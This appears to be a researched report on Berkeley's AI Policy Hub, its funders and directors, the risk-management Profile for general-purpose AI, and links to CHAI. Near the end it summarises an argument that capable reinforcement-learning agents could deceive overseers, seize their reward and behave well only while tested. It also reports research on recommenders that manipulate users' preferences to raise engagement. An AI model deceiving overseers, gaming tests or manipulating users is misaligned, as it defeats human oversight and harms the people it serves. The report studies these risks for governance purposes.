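# The UC Berkeley AI Policy Hub and its links to Berkeley's other AI safety and governance work

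## How two Berkeley centres set up and ran the Hub

The UC Berkeley AI Policy Hub is a fellowship programme that gave graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, a year to research AI policy. It opened in 2022 and took in three groups of six students, the last of which finished in spring 2025. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) ran it through its AI Security Initiative, together with CITRIS, a larger technology institute, which worked through its Policy Lab.

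### Which body sits inside which

CLTC, part of Berkeley's School of Information, was founded in 2015 and studies the future of digital security. In 2019 it started the AI Security Initiative to work on AI risk management, meaning how to anticipate, measure and evaluate the risks of AI systems and how to guide the people who build, use and regulate them. Both dates come from UC Berkeley's early-2026 job advertisement, *Program Director, AI Security Initiative (5219C)*.

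CITRIS, short for the Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society, spans four University of California campuses: Berkeley, Davis, Merced and Santa Cruz. Its policy group began in 2018 as the CITRIS Policy Lab and is now called CITRIS Tech Policy. CITRIS lists responsible AI among the group's interests, along with data privacy, platform governance, digital inclusion and blockchain, whereas the other centre that ran the Hub worked only on AI.

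University bodies can be linked by a formal tie, a shared person or a joint output. A formal tie exists where one body runs, houses or funds another, or where the two have a stated agreement. The School of Information, for example, houses CLTC. A shared person holds roles in two bodies, at the same time or one after the other. Jessica Newman directed the AI Security Initiative and was also an affiliated scholar of the CITRIS Policy Lab, according to her biography from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A joint output is a document or event produced by people acting for two or more bodies, such as the risk-management profile for general-purpose AI that both of the Hub's directors co-wrote.

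None of these implies the others. Newman could have held her CITRIS affiliation without any agreement between the two centres, and a link that depends on one person ends when that person leaves either role.

### The launch and the joint running

The two centres had been in contact before they set up the Hub. In March 2019 CITRIS announced that its new Policy Lab would join CLTC and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from powerful technologies, to host a briefing on AI policy at the State Capitol in Sacramento on 1 April. Three years later the two centres housed the Hub and the Future of Life Institute funded it. A single planned briefing is weak evidence of an earlier partnership, however.

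The formal tie dates from 2022, when CITRIS (2022) announced that the AI Security Initiative and the Policy Lab would run the Hub jointly, starting work that spring and bringing in the first students in the autumn. CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub announces its inaugural cohort* puts the launch in March. CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub welcomes second cohort of graduate fellows* calls the Hub a "joint effort" of CLTC and the Policy Lab. The Hub's web page, which carries CITRIS Policy Lab's *Berkeley AI Policy Symposium Showcases Next-Gen Research on Effective AI Governance* (2025), describes it as "housed at" the AI Security Initiative and the Policy Lab. These descriptions do not conflict, and none makes either partner senior. They all come from the organisers, but they are good evidence of who ran the programme, because CITRIS had no obvious reason to share credit with CLTC for something it ran alone.

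Each centre supplied a co-director. Newman came from the AI Security Initiative at CLTC, and Brandie Nonnecke was the director of the CITRIS Policy Lab. CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub hosts inaugural research symposium* names them both, but the sentence that introduces Newman calls her a "CITRIS affiliated scholar" and doesn't mention her post at CLTC. Read alone, that sentence suggests the Hub was a CITRIS programme with two CITRIS directors. Newman did have that affiliation, but the co-directorship was joint because her main job was at CLTC.

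The Hub took on a new cohort of six fellows each autumn. According to Future of Life Institute's *University of California at Berkeley* (2023), faculty and staff mentored the fellows, who also received training and introductions to policymakers and outside experts. The fellows presented their research at a public symposium at the end of the academic year. The first symposium took place on 20 April 2023 and the third on 22 April 2025.

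It is harder to tell what each centre contributed beyond a director, because the public notices do not show how the two divided the budget or staff time. CITRIS drew on its own researchers for speakers. Stuart Russell, who gave a keynote at the first symposium, held grants as a CITRIS principal investigator, and *Shaping Technology Policy*, in the institute's 2024 annual report, mentions a later keynote by "CITRIS's own Ken Goldberg". CLTC seems to have kept the fuller record of the fellows' work. CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub welcomes new class of fellows*, which announced the third cohort, was a short notice that referred readers to CLTC for the rest, as did a CITRIS retrospective in 2026. This might suggest that CLTC handled more of the daily work, although the Hub's own web page was on the Policy Lab's site.

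### Money from the Future of Life Institute

CLTC and CITRIS's own policy group launched the Hub "with support from the Future of Life Institute", an organisation outside the university, according to CITRIS's March 2026 retrospective, *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub*. The funder's grant page, dated 19 October 2023, lists $600,000 as the "amount recommended".

Future of Life Institute staff published another grant entry on 5 July 2023, with the same title and project summary but no amount. It may record a separate grant, or it may be an earlier version of the October entry. The identical summaries make the second reading only slightly more likely, and it would be a mistake to add the two entries together.

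CITRIS dates the Future of Life Institute's support to the Hub's launch in 2022, more than a year before either grant page appeared, so either some money came earlier or the institute listed the grant late. Divided among all 18 fellows, $600,000 would be about $33,000 each, although part of it may well have paid for staff and events.

Newman had earlier worked as an AI policy specialist with the Hub's funder, the Future of Life Institute, according to CNAS. This may help explain how the three organisations came to know one another, but it doesn't show how the Institute chose its grants.

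### New directors at both centres

Both co-directors' posts have since changed hands. Nonnecke left first, for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that works on AI policy. Her exact leaving date is not public, but it fell between the end of January and late July 2025. On 31 January CITRIS still described her as its own when it reported on AI guidelines she had co-written. By late July she was writing for her new employer, whose page *Brandie Nonnecke* lists an analysis of the White House's AI Action Plan published in the week the plan came out. It is unclear whether she was still co-director when the third cohort presented its work in April.

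When Nonnecke left, the Hub also lost someone it had shared with two bodies it counted as collaborators, the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology and the Goldman School of Public Policy. The same profile lists her as a former faculty director of the center and a former associate research professor at the school.

Camille Crittenden, the executive director of CITRIS, took over its policy group, and CITRIS now lists her as director of CITRIS Tech Policy. This may be temporary, since on 5 October 2026 CITRIS called for nominations for a faculty director to lead the group.

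The change at CLTC came about a year after Nonnecke's. The university advertised for a new director of the AI Security Initiative, with a first review of applications on 17 March 2026. Nada Madkour, already a researcher there, appears to have got the job. *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile* (2026), Bay Area Science's listing for a webinar she was to moderate, shows that she was still a senior researcher on 11 February. Her profile, *Nada Madkour*, online by August 2026, gives her title as Director of the AI Security Initiative. The profile is her own statement and doesn't say when she was appointed, but it fits the timing of the advertisement well.

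It is unclear when Newman left the directorship, what she did next, and whether she kept any role in the Hub. The CNAS biography and Tech Policy Press' *Jessica Newman*, both undated, still list her as director of the Initiative and co-director of the Hub. If Madkour is director, both are out of date on the first title, which makes them poor evidence for the second.

The advertisement does not name the Hub, although the director's duties include supervising "research fellows and graduate student researchers", a phrase broad enough to cover Hub fellows. It allots a quarter of the director's time to running the Initiative, a quarter to the director's own research, a fifth to raising money, and a tenth each to supervision, outside standards bodies and events. Newman had combined the director's job with a role at the Hub. CLTC apparently either did not think the Hub role worth mentioning to her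 successor or no longer had it to offer.

### Whether the Hub is still running

CITRIS has announced neither the Hub's closure nor a fourth cohort in its policy news. There was probably no 2025–26 cohort. In its March 2026 retrospective, CITRIS counted three cohorts and 18 fellows, which matches the groups of 2022–23, 2023–24 and 2024–25. CITRIS would surely have counted a group that started in autumn 2025, since it would have been halfway through its year by then.

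The evidence for 2026–27 is weaker because it rests only on the lack of an announcement. CITRIS announced the third cohort on 3 September 2024, at the start of the academic year. The policy news CITRIS lists up to 28 October 2026 includes no cohort announcement in autumn 2025 or autumn 2026. CLTC could have announced a cohort that CITRIS did not report, though that would be odd for a joint programme.

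The retrospective describes the fellowship in the past tense (the Hub "welcomed" three cohorts), but CITRIS's one-line summary of the same item in its news list uses the present (the Hub "recognizes" its fellows). The tense of a web notice is weak evidence of whether the programme has ended. A programme that was between grants or waiting for new directors would leave much the same record as one that had ended, and there has been a gap in leadership on both sides.

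CITRIS has meanwhile built up other programmes for students. On 28 October 2026 it opened applications for a 2026–27 "responsible tech fellowship", which is separate from the Hub. The fellowship is open to undergraduates and graduate students from all four CITRIS campuses. Its previous round offered internships in state government, whereas the Hub offered a year of research at Berkeley. CITRIS has also run a graduate short course on technology policy since autumn 2025. It does not present either programme as the Hub's successor.

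### Joint work since the last cohort

The two centres have continued to work together after both changes of director. On 1 October 2026 CITRIS invited Berkeley's faculty, staff, postdoctoral researchers and students to a practical session on dealing with federal and state government, which its Tech Policy group was holding jointly with CLTC. The session covered academics' engagement with government in general, and the notice does not connect it with the Hub.

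In 2026, each centre did most of its AI policy work alone or with other partners. The AI Security Initiative launched its risk-management guidance for AI agents in February with a panel from its own staff, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the World Economic Forum; Bay Area Science lists nobody from CITRIS. CITRIS Tech Policy organised a workshop on AI governance on 30 April with the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, according to Funcheap's *AI Governance Workshop*. This pattern had begun by October 2025, when CITRIS hosted a campus summit on technology policy with the Goldman School and the School of Information, as CITRIS's *Summit caps UC Berkeley’s first Tech Policy Week* reports. CITRIS did not list CLTC as a host, although the School of Information is CLTC's parent.

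## The risk-management profile for general-purpose AI

The Hub's co-directors, Jessica Newman and Brandie Nonnecke, helped write the AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI and Foundation Models (the Profile). It is voluntary guidance for organisations building large AI models that others can adapt to many tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. Version 1.0 came out in late 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025. The Profile's authorship and funding suggest that it was the work of the two centres, mostly CLTC, rather than of the Hub.

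### How a developer uses it

The Profile builds on the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023. NIST's framework is also voluntary and applies to all kinds of AI. It divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies and who is responsible for what. Map means identifying risks in context, Measure means rating how trustworthy a system is, and Manage means deciding which risks to reduce, avoid or accept. Each function has numbered subcategories, such as Map 1.5, which covers how much risk the organisation will tolerate.

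*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) goes through these subcategories in turn and adds advice for developers of general-purpose models. Some entries run to several pages, while Map 1.4, on business value, has no added advice. Much of the text comes from NIST's own supporting documents, from which the Berkeley group took the passages it thought most useful for such models. The advice covers both open and closed models, including research models used only within the organisation.

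Few developers would apply all of it, so the group picked out nine high-priority steps as the minimum.

| Function | High-priority steps (subcategory) |
|---|---|
| Govern | Take on the risk tasks that the organisation is best placed to do (2.1); report risk factors to regulators, users and other developers (4.2) |
| Map | Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and impacts (1.1); set risk-tolerance thresholds (1.5); identify whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm (5.1) |
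| Measure | Use red teams, who attack or misuse the model to find its dangers (1.1); track important risks that nobody can yet measure (1.1, 3.2) |
| Manage | Go back over the other steps at each go/no-go decision (1.1); apply controls such as audits, gradual scale-up and staged release (1.3, 2.3, 2.4) |

Map 1.5 and Manage 1.1 work as a pair. Under Map 1.5, a developer sets thresholds in advance for the risks it will not accept, stated as numbers, descriptions or both. The thresholds must rule out any substantial probability of severe or catastrophic outcomes that the developer cannot adequately mitigate. One example is AI agents that could cause physical or psychological harm and might well not follow human intentions, in ways nobody can yet reliably prevent or detect. A developer with that threshold would neither build nor release such agents. Barrett and colleagues suggest leaving a margin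 of safety between the threshold and the worst plausible failure when a model's abilities are hard to foresee.

Under Manage 1.1, the developer compares its latest findings with the limits it has set, both before a major investment in training and again before release. If the model exceeds those limits, the developer should stop safely "until risks can be sufficiently managed", as NIST's framework already provides.

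The profile's weak point is that developers set their own thresholds. Map 1.5 does not quantify "substantial", so two companies could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same model. Under the guidance, developers should consider widely shared ideas of unacceptable risk as well as their own risk tolerance. This leaves less room for lax thresholds, although developers still decide where to set them.

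### Worked example: a hundredfold increase in training compute

Manage 1.3 contains one of the profile's few numerical rules. It calls for developers of the most advanced models to increase the computing power used for training only in steps, for example by no more than tripling it each time, and to test the model after every step.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 100 times the compute of its last one. Four threefold steps would reach only 81 times, so it needs a fifth. If the five steps are equal, each multiplies the compute by about 2.5, and the red team examines the model at roughly 2.5, 6.3, 16, 40 and 100 times the starting level. If the developer went straight to 100, the red team could examine the model only once, after the developer had spent all the money.

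The reasoning is that nobody can reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do, but a dangerous ability may show up in partial form in a smaller model, when there is still time to respond. Some researchers have argued that abilities that seem to appear suddenly would have looked more gradual under different metrics. Barrett and colleagues treat this as a reason to test smaller models, which seems right because early tests are more useful if abilities grow gradually.

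If every step is a separate training run from scratch, the four intermediate runs in this example use about 65 units of compute on top of the final 100. Testing partly trained versions within a single run would add much less compute, and the wording seems to allow either approach.

The guidance calls for especially heavy testing when compute at least triples, or when data or model size doubles, but it does not forbid such jumps. The rule covers only the scale of training, so new abilities gained from better tools or prompts would not trigger it. Measure 3.2 partly covers that gap by calling for a new risk assessment when significant new abilities are discovered after release.

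An earlier form of the rule appears in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022), a paper by four of the same people. The paper asks developers only to "consider" raising compute by no more than threefold at a time, and to "consider" testing after each increase. Version 1.1 removes "consider" in both places.

### Tests on released models and evidence of use

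The group tested version 1.0 on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, which were already public. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) describes how the group rated each model's developer on every high-priority step. The ratings were high, medium or low, or "unclear" where the group found too little information. For version 1.1, the group tested newer models and published the results as a separate document.

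They acknowledge two problems with the 2023 exercise. They used only public information, so a poor rating might reflect a company's secrecy rather than its practices. They also judged finished models from outside, whereas a developer would apply the guidance while building one. They argue that the ratings still help show what the steps mean for real systems, and they published a detailed rationale for each rating. That defence is reasonable, but the same people wrote the guidance and rated the models, and the exercise could not show whether following the Profile makes a model safer.

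There is little evidence that developers or regulators use the Profile. More than 100 people from industry, government, universities and civil society contributed to version 1.0. Organisations that build large models commented on drafts, but that does not show that they adopted the Profile. Developers' influence on the Profile is easier to trace. The group based some of its advice on what OpenAI, DeepMind and Hugging Face were already doing, such as OpenAI's 2019 list of ways that people might misuse its GPT-2 model.

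The group produced a document for regulators that matches its guidance to the EU AI Act and to ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk. The document is the group's own work and does not imply endorsement by EU officials.

The 2022 paper has come closest to official use. In its February 2023 revision, Barrett and colleagues added a note for readers "referred to this document as an informative reference" for two of NIST's subcategories, Map 1.1 and Map 5.1. They don't name who was referring readers to the paper, but presumably it was NIST or someone working with its framework.

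### Limits the authors admit

The Profile is voluntary, but Barrett and colleagues argued in 2022 that insurers and courts may come to expect companies to follow NIST's guidance as part of taking due care, and that governments sometimes turn voluntary standards into law. In December 2023 they called for mandatory standards and for regulators with the power to enforce them, citing the recent upheaval in OpenAI's leadership as a sign of how fragile voluntary commitments are.

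The Profile is also limited in scope. It is for organisations that build models, and it leaves out some of what a hospital or bank would need to know before using one, as well as general matters such as securing a company's network. Barrett and colleagues expect users to combine it with guidance for their own sector and ordinary cybersecurity standards, which is reasonable but adds to the work.

Models with downloadable weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) are harder to manage, because once a developer has released the weights, it cannot shut down the systems that other people build with them. The group advises developers of models near the frontier to offer restricted access first and to release the weights only after a long enough period without serious harm. Supporters of open models could object that this delays outside scrutiny, but the group argues that much of the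 benefit of openness can come from better documentation or from opening up smaller models. The test for release is "a sufficient level of confidence" in safety, and the developer again decides when its model has passed.

The last problem is that the guidance can become outdated. The group acknowledges that good practice in this area is still new and that the guidance rests "ultimately" on its own judgement. Version 1.1 listed the reporting duties in a US executive order on AI among the rules for developers to check, but the order was revoked on 20 January 2025, the month of publication, and the group could only add footnotes about it. The group hopes to update the profile every year. It also wants its advice to last ten years, which looks optimistic given what happened with AI agents.

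### From the 2022 paper to AI agents

Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks, Newman and Nonnecke wrote the 2022 paper. They thought NIST's framework raised the subject of catastrophic risk without giving developers enough detail on how to handle it. They recommended, among other things, that NIST write a separate profile for general-purpose AI, and they sketched what might go under each of the framework's four functions. The Berkeley group later wrote a profile itself. Evan R. Murphy and Krystal Jackson joined the original four for version 1.0, and Nada Madkour and Deepika Raman joined for version 1.1.

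Version 1.1 lists six of its eight authors (Barrett, Newman, Madkour, Murphy, Jackson and Raman) under the AI Security Initiative at CLTC. It lists Nonnecke under the CITRIS Policy Lab and the Goldman School of Public Policy, and Hendrycks under the Berkeley AI Research Lab. Some of these may be past affiliations, since the list includes posts that people held when they did their main work on either version. By December 2023, for example, Hendrycks had finished his doctorate and was running the Center for AI Safety, a separate nonprofit.

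Version 1.1 left guidance on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, for later. Barrett and colleagues wrote that they did not yet know enough about agents to give much practical advice. The Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile followed about a year later, in February 2026. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), it runs to 67 pages and grades agents from L0, under direct human control, to L5, where the user only observes. Agents at the top two levels need extra safeguards, including emergency shutdown and full activity logs. The guidance covers the whole system around a model, including its tools and its interactions with other agents. A group of agents can fail in ways that testing each agent alone would miss.

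Like its predecessor, the new profile builds on a voluntary framework, and a university centre cannot require anything of a developer, though PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, often writes that the profile "mandates" or "requires" things. The group concedes that many methods for measuring these risks are underdeveloped, and that managing agents takes more resources than managing general-purpose models. If a developer cannot see an agent's reasoning well enough, the group suggests treating the agent as untrusted and restricting it from outside.

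Madkour, Newman, Raman, Jackson, Murphy and Charlotte Yuan wrote the new profile. Nonnecke, previously the only author from CITRIS, had left Berkeley by then and did not take part, so the new profile has no CITRIS author. Barrett and Hendrycks are not listed either, so her absence doesn't suggest a falling-out between the centres.

### Whether the Profile is a Hub output

The case for calling the Profile a Hub product rests on the Hub's two co-directors, who both signed versions 1.0 and 1.1. But they signed version 1.1 under their own centres. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* likewise credits researchers affiliated with CLTC and the CITRIS Policy Lab, and does not mention the Hub. CITRIS was publicising the Hub at the time, so it had good reason to mention the Hub if the Profile had been one of its products.

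None of the Hub's 18 fellows co-wrote the profile. Murphy and Jackson were "non-resident research fellows" of the AI Security Initiative, which is a different position from the Hub's fellowship for graduate students. Barrett and colleagues also thank a hundred or so people by name for comments, and no Hub fellow seems to be among them, although the list ends with "as well as others".

The dates and funders also fit this reading. The 2022 paper first appeared that June, before the Hub's first students arrived. The Future of Life Institute funded the Hub, whereas version 1.1 of the Profile credits Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Profile is therefore a joint output of the two centres, with CLTC doing most of the work. The co-directors probably drew on it when they taught and advised fellows, but that would make it only background material for the Hub's programme.

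### Open Philanthropy's grants and BERI's part

Most of the grant money for this line of work went outside the two centres, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit independent of the university that handles money and staff for academic research on existential risk. Each time Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, recommended a grant to CLTC, it also recommended a larger one to BERI for related work.

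| Date | To BERI | To CLTC |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | $300,000 | $25,000 |
| April 2022 | $210,000 | $20,000 |
| February 2024 | $713,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $1,223,000 | $245,000 |

Open Philanthropy earmarked its 2021 and 2022 gifts to CLTC for the AI Security Initiative's work on AI standards, and it describes its 2022 grant to BERI as being for AI safety standards. By 2024 the stated purpose had become risk-management frameworks and the analysis of standards, both in Open Philanthropy's *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* (2024) and in its matching grant to BERI. The February date for CLTC's $200,000 comes from the foundation Good Ventures' record of the same grant, *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* (2024).

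BERI received about five times as much as CLTC. The total, nearly $1.5 million, is more than twice the $600,000 that the Future of Life Institute listed for the Hub. The stated purposes are broad, so the whole sum can't be treated as the cost of the Profile. Funding for this work began with the first pair of grants, about eight months before the Hub launched.

BERI is not listed among the affiliations in version 1.1, despite its share of the money. On the title slide of an October 2023 talk, *Future Proof?*, Barrett (2023) listed himself as both a visiting scholar at CLTC's AI Security Initiative and a senior policy analyst at BERI. The likeliest explanation is that BERI employed Barrett, the Profile's lead author, while CLTC gave him a university base, and that much of BERI's grant money went on salaries. BERI may have employed some of his co-authors on the same terms, but the evidence covers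 only Barrett.

The arrangement went beyond one man holding two jobs. The grants came in matched pairs over three years. According to Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles grant data, the investor Jaan Tallinn gave $141,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round for general support of what is now called the "BERI-CLTC Collaboration", with BERI as the receiving organisation. Version 1.1 had already credited the same fund in January 2025, so that credit was almost certainly for earlier funding.

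## Links with the Center for Human-Compatible AI

On the Hub's web page, the CITRIS Policy Lab lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and five other Berkeley departments and centres with which the Hub "collaborate[s]", but it gives no details of the collaboration. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, founded and directs CHAI. By its own account, the Hub had two host organisations, and CHAI was not one of them.

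The Hub and CHAI had different purposes. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) describes CHAI's objective as turning AI research "towards provably beneficial systems". On this view, designers should be able to prove that a system will work in both expected and unexpected situations, rather than rely on its seeming to work. CHAI is part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab, and CHAI students published 32 papers in the year to April 2023, most of them technical. The Hub trained students of law, social welfare and public policy, as well as computer scientists, to turn research into recommendations for policymakers.

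CHAI also had its own contacts with policymakers, so its policy work is not evidence of a link with the Hub. In early 2023 Russell met several US senators' staff and advised negotiators on the EU AI Act. According to his report, he helped get recommender systems classed as "high-risk" in the Act. The European Parliament backed that classification in 2023, but the final Act left it out.

### Micah Carroll's fellowship

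Micah Carroll is the best-documented person to have belonged to both the Hub and CHAI. He began a doctorate in 2020 under Russell and Anca Dragan, another CHAI professor, and was still a CHAI student when he joined the Hub's first cohort in autumn 2022. In April 2023 he presented his work at the Hub's first symposium, where Russell was a keynote speaker, though CITRIS did not mention Russell's post at CHAI.

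Carroll studied recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos a person sees. A short-sighted recommender picks whatever the user is likely to engage with now. Companies increasingly use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a reward over time, in this case engagement. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, so an RL recommender can increase engagement by changing what its users want, even if nobody at the company intends it.

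In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a former CHAI student by then at MIT, proposed a way to detect, before a company releases a recommender, how it would shift users' preferences. They train a model on records of what a recommender showed each user and what the user picked. The model infers users' preferences and predicts how they will change. They can then run a new recommender on simulated users and see how those users' preferences change.

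They judge a shift by comparing it with changes they consider fairly safe. One comparison is with the user's initial preferences, which is crude because people's tastes change anyway. The other is with "natural" shifts, the changes that would occur if the user saw randomly selected items.

The distance between a preference shift and a safe one is calculated from engagement. Each item is a vector *x*, each set of preferences is a vector *u*, and engagement is their dot product, *x·u*, which is high when the two point the same way. At each step, the distance grows by *x·u*(actual) − *x·u*(safe). Suppose all the vectors have length one, a user's preferences start at 130°, and a recommender shows items at 270° until the user's preferences point there too. Engagement with each item is then 1 under the new preferences but about −0.77 under the old ones. If the initial preferences are treated as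 the safe ones, each further step adds about 1.77 to the distance.

### What the simulations found

Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users. The users all started with similar tastes, and the researchers made them more predictable in two regions of the space of possible preferences, so that a recommender could gain by pushing them there. They then trained short-sighted and RL recommenders, with and without a penalty for unsafe shifts. The table shows each recommender's average engagement, judged by the preferences users had at each step, by their initial preferences and by their "natural" ones.

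| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the RL recommender earned about 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its choices had no value to users when judged by their initial tastes. The short-sighted recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less, so a ban on long-term optimisation would not remove the problem.

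The penalty raised the RL recommender's total from 6.33 to 16.05. Part of that gain was inevitable, because the penalised system was trained on the same three scores that make up the total. The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree.

These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change, which no company has. Using its learned model instead, the group estimated a total of 7.17 for an unpenalised RL recommender whose true total was 3.36, but it still correctly ranked the penalised version first. A regulator could perhaps use such estimates to tell which of two recommenders is safer, but they would be a poor basis for a pass mark.

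The group acknowledges that it chose a setting where an RL system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways. The paper is good evidence that manipulation can emerge from ordinary training, but not of how often real platforms manipulate people.

### What came of it in policy

According to Russell, Carroll's aim at the Hub was to explore how recent research on recommender systems could become "policy-relevant information". The 2022 paper was at most a starting point for this work, since earlier versions date from 2021 and the Office of Naval Research funded it. An obvious next step would have been to propose requiring platforms to estimate preference shifts before releasing a recommender system, which the paper already urges designers to do voluntarily.

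It is unclear whether Carroll wrote such a proposal. His website lists no policy paper from the fellowship and doesn't mention the Hub. This is only weak evidence that he didn't write one, because the list covers academic publications and might leave out a short policy brief. In 2023 he co-wrote papers on manipulation by AI systems, harms from algorithms that act more independently, and divisive content on social media. All three are relevant to policy, but only their dates connect them with the fellowship.

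Micah Carroll has since gone on leave from his doctorate to join OpenAI's safety team, according to his profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. His interests there include AI deception and how to monitor AI systems, which are closer to CHAI's field than to the Hub's.

### The Supreme Court brief in Gonzalez v. Google

While Carroll was a fellow, Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at CHAI, filed a brief with the US Supreme Court together with Brandie Nonnecke (one of the Hub's directors), the Center for Democracy and Technology (a digital rights group) and other scholars. Russell describes the case without naming it, but the legal question and the dates match Gonzalez v. Google.

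The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, a student whom Islamic State gunmen killed in Paris in 2015, sued Google over YouTube's recommendations of the group's videos. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for publishing what other people post. The family argued that a targeted recommendation is the platform's own act and falls outside that protection.

Stray, Nonnecke and their co-signers proposed that a platform's liability should depend on whether it contributed to harmful effects, not on the type of algorithm it used. If some kinds of recommendation lost legal protection, they argued, companies would have less reason to develop new ways of selecting content, including the safer ones that CHAI wants to build.

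There is a good case for this, since every feed needs some rule for ordering posts, and it is hard to separate neutral rules from targeted ones. But the alternative puts a heavy burden on the person suing, who would have to prove what the algorithm contributed while the platform holds most of the data. Carroll's method was meant to estimate effects of roughly this kind, though nothing suggests that he and the brief's signers coordinated their work.

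Russell writes that lawyers or justices cited the brief at the oral argument, and that the Court "ultimately agreed" that making platforms liable for users' speech was the wrong way to regulate AI in the media. The second claim overstates the result, because in May 2023 the Court declined to rule on Section 230 and so neither accepted nor rejected the brief's argument. It sent the case back to the lower court because the family's claim looked likely to fail anyway under Twitter v. Taamneh, a ruling of the same day on what counts as aiding terrorism.

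CHAI and the CITRIS Policy Lab produced the brief jointly. Russell identifies Nonnecke by her post at the Policy Lab. She had already worked on the subject there. In April 2022, according to CITRIS, the Policy Lab launched a database of federal bills to change Section 230. Russell mentions neither the Hub nor Jessica Newman, its other director, in his account of the brief.

### Affiliates and speakers

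Nonnecke also had a more direct tie to CHAI. CHAI's *Our People* page lists her as an affiliate, with a biography that mentions her co-directorship of the Hub, so she apparently held both roles at the same time. The page is undated and still gives the Berkeley posts she left in 2025, so it is unclear when the affiliation began or whether it continues. Newman is not listed as an affiliate.

The title of CHAI affiliate may not involve much work. CHAI has about 30 affiliates, including philosophers, sociologists and economists, and many of them work at other universities. Ken Goldberg, a keynote speaker at the Hub's 2024 symposium, is also an affiliate, but he leads a robotics programme at CITRIS, which is a likelier reason for the invitation.

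### CHAI's presence in the Profile

Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the Profile, is on CHAI's list of former doctoral students. The Profile also thanks about a hundred commenters, including Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and CHAI affiliate, and Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who finished his doctorate at CHAI in 2021. These two acknowledgements are weak evidence of a partnership between the centres, and even weaker evidence of one between CHAI and the Hub, which did not produce the Profile.

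CHAI's ideas are easier to find in the text. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2019 work by Russell on AI that could improve itself. They also quote *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), a three-page article in *Science* by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Hadfield and Russell. Cohen (a postdoctoral researcher under Russell), Hadfield and Russell have CHAI posts or affiliations. The Profile also thanks Kolt.

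The article is about long-term planning agents, AI systems that plan over long periods to reach a goal. An agent trained by reinforcement learning tries to get as much reward as it can. A capable enough agent may get more by taking control of the reward than by doing what people want, and people who could stop it would then be an obstacle. Cohen and colleagues argue that this gives the agent an incentive to deceive those people, and that other long-term planners have the same incentive. Tests are unlikely to reveal the danger, since an agent that recognises a test can behave well until it is over.

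They conclude that governments should not permit developers to build "sufficiently capable" agents of this kind, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Developers would also have to report relevant work. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), a position paper by other researchers, calls the argument compelling. The proposal depends heavily on how regulators define "sufficiently capable", and they would have to do so without relying on the tests that the proposal's authors distrust.

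Barrett and colleagues write that they take the warning seriously, and they advise "great caution" in building agents, but they don't adopt the ban. Adopting it would be hard without changing their method, because the Profile relies on developers testing a model and stopping if it exceeds their limits, and Cohen and colleagues think the tests would fail for some agents. The citation is evidence that Barrett and colleagues read CHAI's work but disagreed with it on an important point.

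### Advisers, money and agreements

CITRIS counts 11 faculty advisers to the Hub but does not name them in its retrospective. Russell and Dragan are plausible candidates because they supervised Carroll's doctorate, but that is a guess. Carroll is the only fellow with a documented position at CHAI. Other fellows may have worked with its professors or affiliates without holding one.

There is no public record of a shared grant, a jointly employed staff member or a written agreement between CHAI and the Hub, though such arrangements are often not public. Their known funding was separate. CHAI relied on gifts from independent donors and won government money for a workshop in October 2022, while the Future of Life Institute supported the Hub.

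CHAI and CLTC come closest to sharing staff through BERI, the nonprofit that also supported CLTC's work on AI standards. BERI employs Russell's assistant, who works at CHAI, and apparently had a similar arrangement with Barrett at CLTC. Andrew Critch, a part-time CHAI scientist, also supports BERI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the Profile's funders. None of these arrangements involved the Hub.

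## Fellows, faculty advisers and other Berkeley programmes

The Hub reached most of the campus through its 18 fellows. They were already Berkeley graduate students, and the doctoral students among them would normally have had a supervisor and a research topic in their home department. The Hub added mentors, training and introductions to policymakers.

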